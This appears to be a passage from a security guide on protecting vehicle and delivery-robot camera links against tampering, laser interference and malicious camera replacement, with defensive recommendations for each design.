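**Handing over control** to a person takes time, since a driver may need several seconds to understand the situation. A remote operator may be watching the same false video, so they need a view that does not pass through the suspect link.

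Stopping after a failed check can be dangerous in a fast lane or on a railway crossing. It can also be what the attacker wants, as with the robber in Peri and Wool's threat model. Authentication keeps the robber from inserting a false stop sign into the video, but if the car stops whenever a check fails, the robber can stop it by corrupting a few frames. Integrity protection lets the computer identify which frames to trust, but it doesn't guarantee that any trustworthy frames will arrive.

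An attacker can deny use of the camera without touching the link. When Kühr and colleagues pointed an ordinary rangefinder's laser at a camera from 10 metres away, the detector missed a stop sign just above the laser and reported a building as a train with a score of 0.99. An authentication tag on that image would still have been valid, because the laser interfered before the image was tagged. With the sensor's high dynamic range mode, which merges several exposures, the detector found the sign but still did not label the building correctly.

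After a long failure, the camera should have to authenticate again and deliver valid frames for several seconds before the vehicle returns to normal speed. Otherwise, an attacker could make the vehicle speed up and slow down at will.

### Replacing a camera after a repair

If a car accepts only its original camera, it cannot be driven once a stone breaks that camera, so workshops need a way to register a replacement. That procedure is also the easiest way to install a malicious camera. If registration requires only a diagnostic tool, anyone who has one can get a malicious camera past the identity check.

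The workshop should request the manufacturer's permission for one particular vehicle and camera. While the vehicle is parked, the computer checks the new camera's certificate, stores its identity and deletes the old camera's. If the system uses pre-shared keys, the camera and computer both receive a new key that no other vehicle uses. The manufacturer keeps a record outside the workshop's control. Independent garages need the same access, or owners will look for ways to disable the check.

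Before returning the car, the mechanic can reconnect the old camera and confirm that the computer rejects it. If the vehicle uses a noise fingerprint, the mechanic also has to take a new one from the replacement camera's sensor. A mechanic who replaces the computer has to register every camera's identity on the new one.

### A delivery robot with a USB camera

For a robot that travels along pavements at 6 km/h, crosses roads at traffic lights and runs ROS 2, the most likely attacker is someone with an hour's access to it at the depot. That person could use a USB cable containing a small computer, which Wu and colleagues have already demonstrated.

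*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes tracking and motion prediction as functions that self-driving cars have and ground robots typically lack. Without a tracker, one false frame may be enough to change the robot's path, although the robot moves only 8 centimetres per frame.

The owner should first buy a lidar or a set of ultrasonic sensors on separate wiring that can stop the motors without input from the detector. This guards against the detector missing a pedestrian for any reason. A locked housing around the camera and cable makes it harder to insert a tampering device, and a switch can record each time the housing is opened. In ROS 2, the camera driver should run in its own process with ROS 2 security set to "Enforce". Random exposure changes could reveal a replayed recording, but not a device that edits live frames. At the next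 redesign, the owner can choose a camera that authenticates its images.

If a check fails while the robot is on the pavement, the robot should stop. If it fails in the middle of a road, the robot should continue slowly to the far kerb, using its other sensors. Denial of service matters less for the robot than for a car, since anyone can already stop the robot by standing in front of it.

The main remaining risk is that a device fitted by an insider creates a false green light, which no distance sensor can detect. The robot should cross at lights only with permission from an operator who has a separate view, or take another route.

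### A car with a CSI-2 camera over SerDes

The second system is a front camera on a car that travels at up to 120 km/h. The most likely attacker is a workshop, and without protection the link should have a risk rating of 3 or 4.

Here the owner, in practice the manufacturer, should choose a sensor and processor that support end-to-end tags and use them to protect every pixel. The sensor and processor should agree on new keys at each start, and the processor should compare frame numbers with its own clock. Control commands need tags too, but a camera built to the 2024 specifications may not support them. In that case, the processor should at least confirm that the sensor used the requested exposure. Radar must be able to trigger braking on its own, and only the manufacturer should authorise a new camera.

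Even with these measures, a device in the cable can make every frame fail the check whenever the attacker chooses. The car then slows down and continues on radar, which is unpleasant but much safer than relying on a false picture. Interference can also still change the image before the sensor computes its tag.

The most serious remaining risk is malicious software on the receiving computer, which can paste a green light into a frame after the frame has passed the check. Every test on the cable would still pass. The manufacturer should spend the next part of its budget on isolating the memory that holds frames between the check and the detector, then repeat the altered-rows test from inside the computer.
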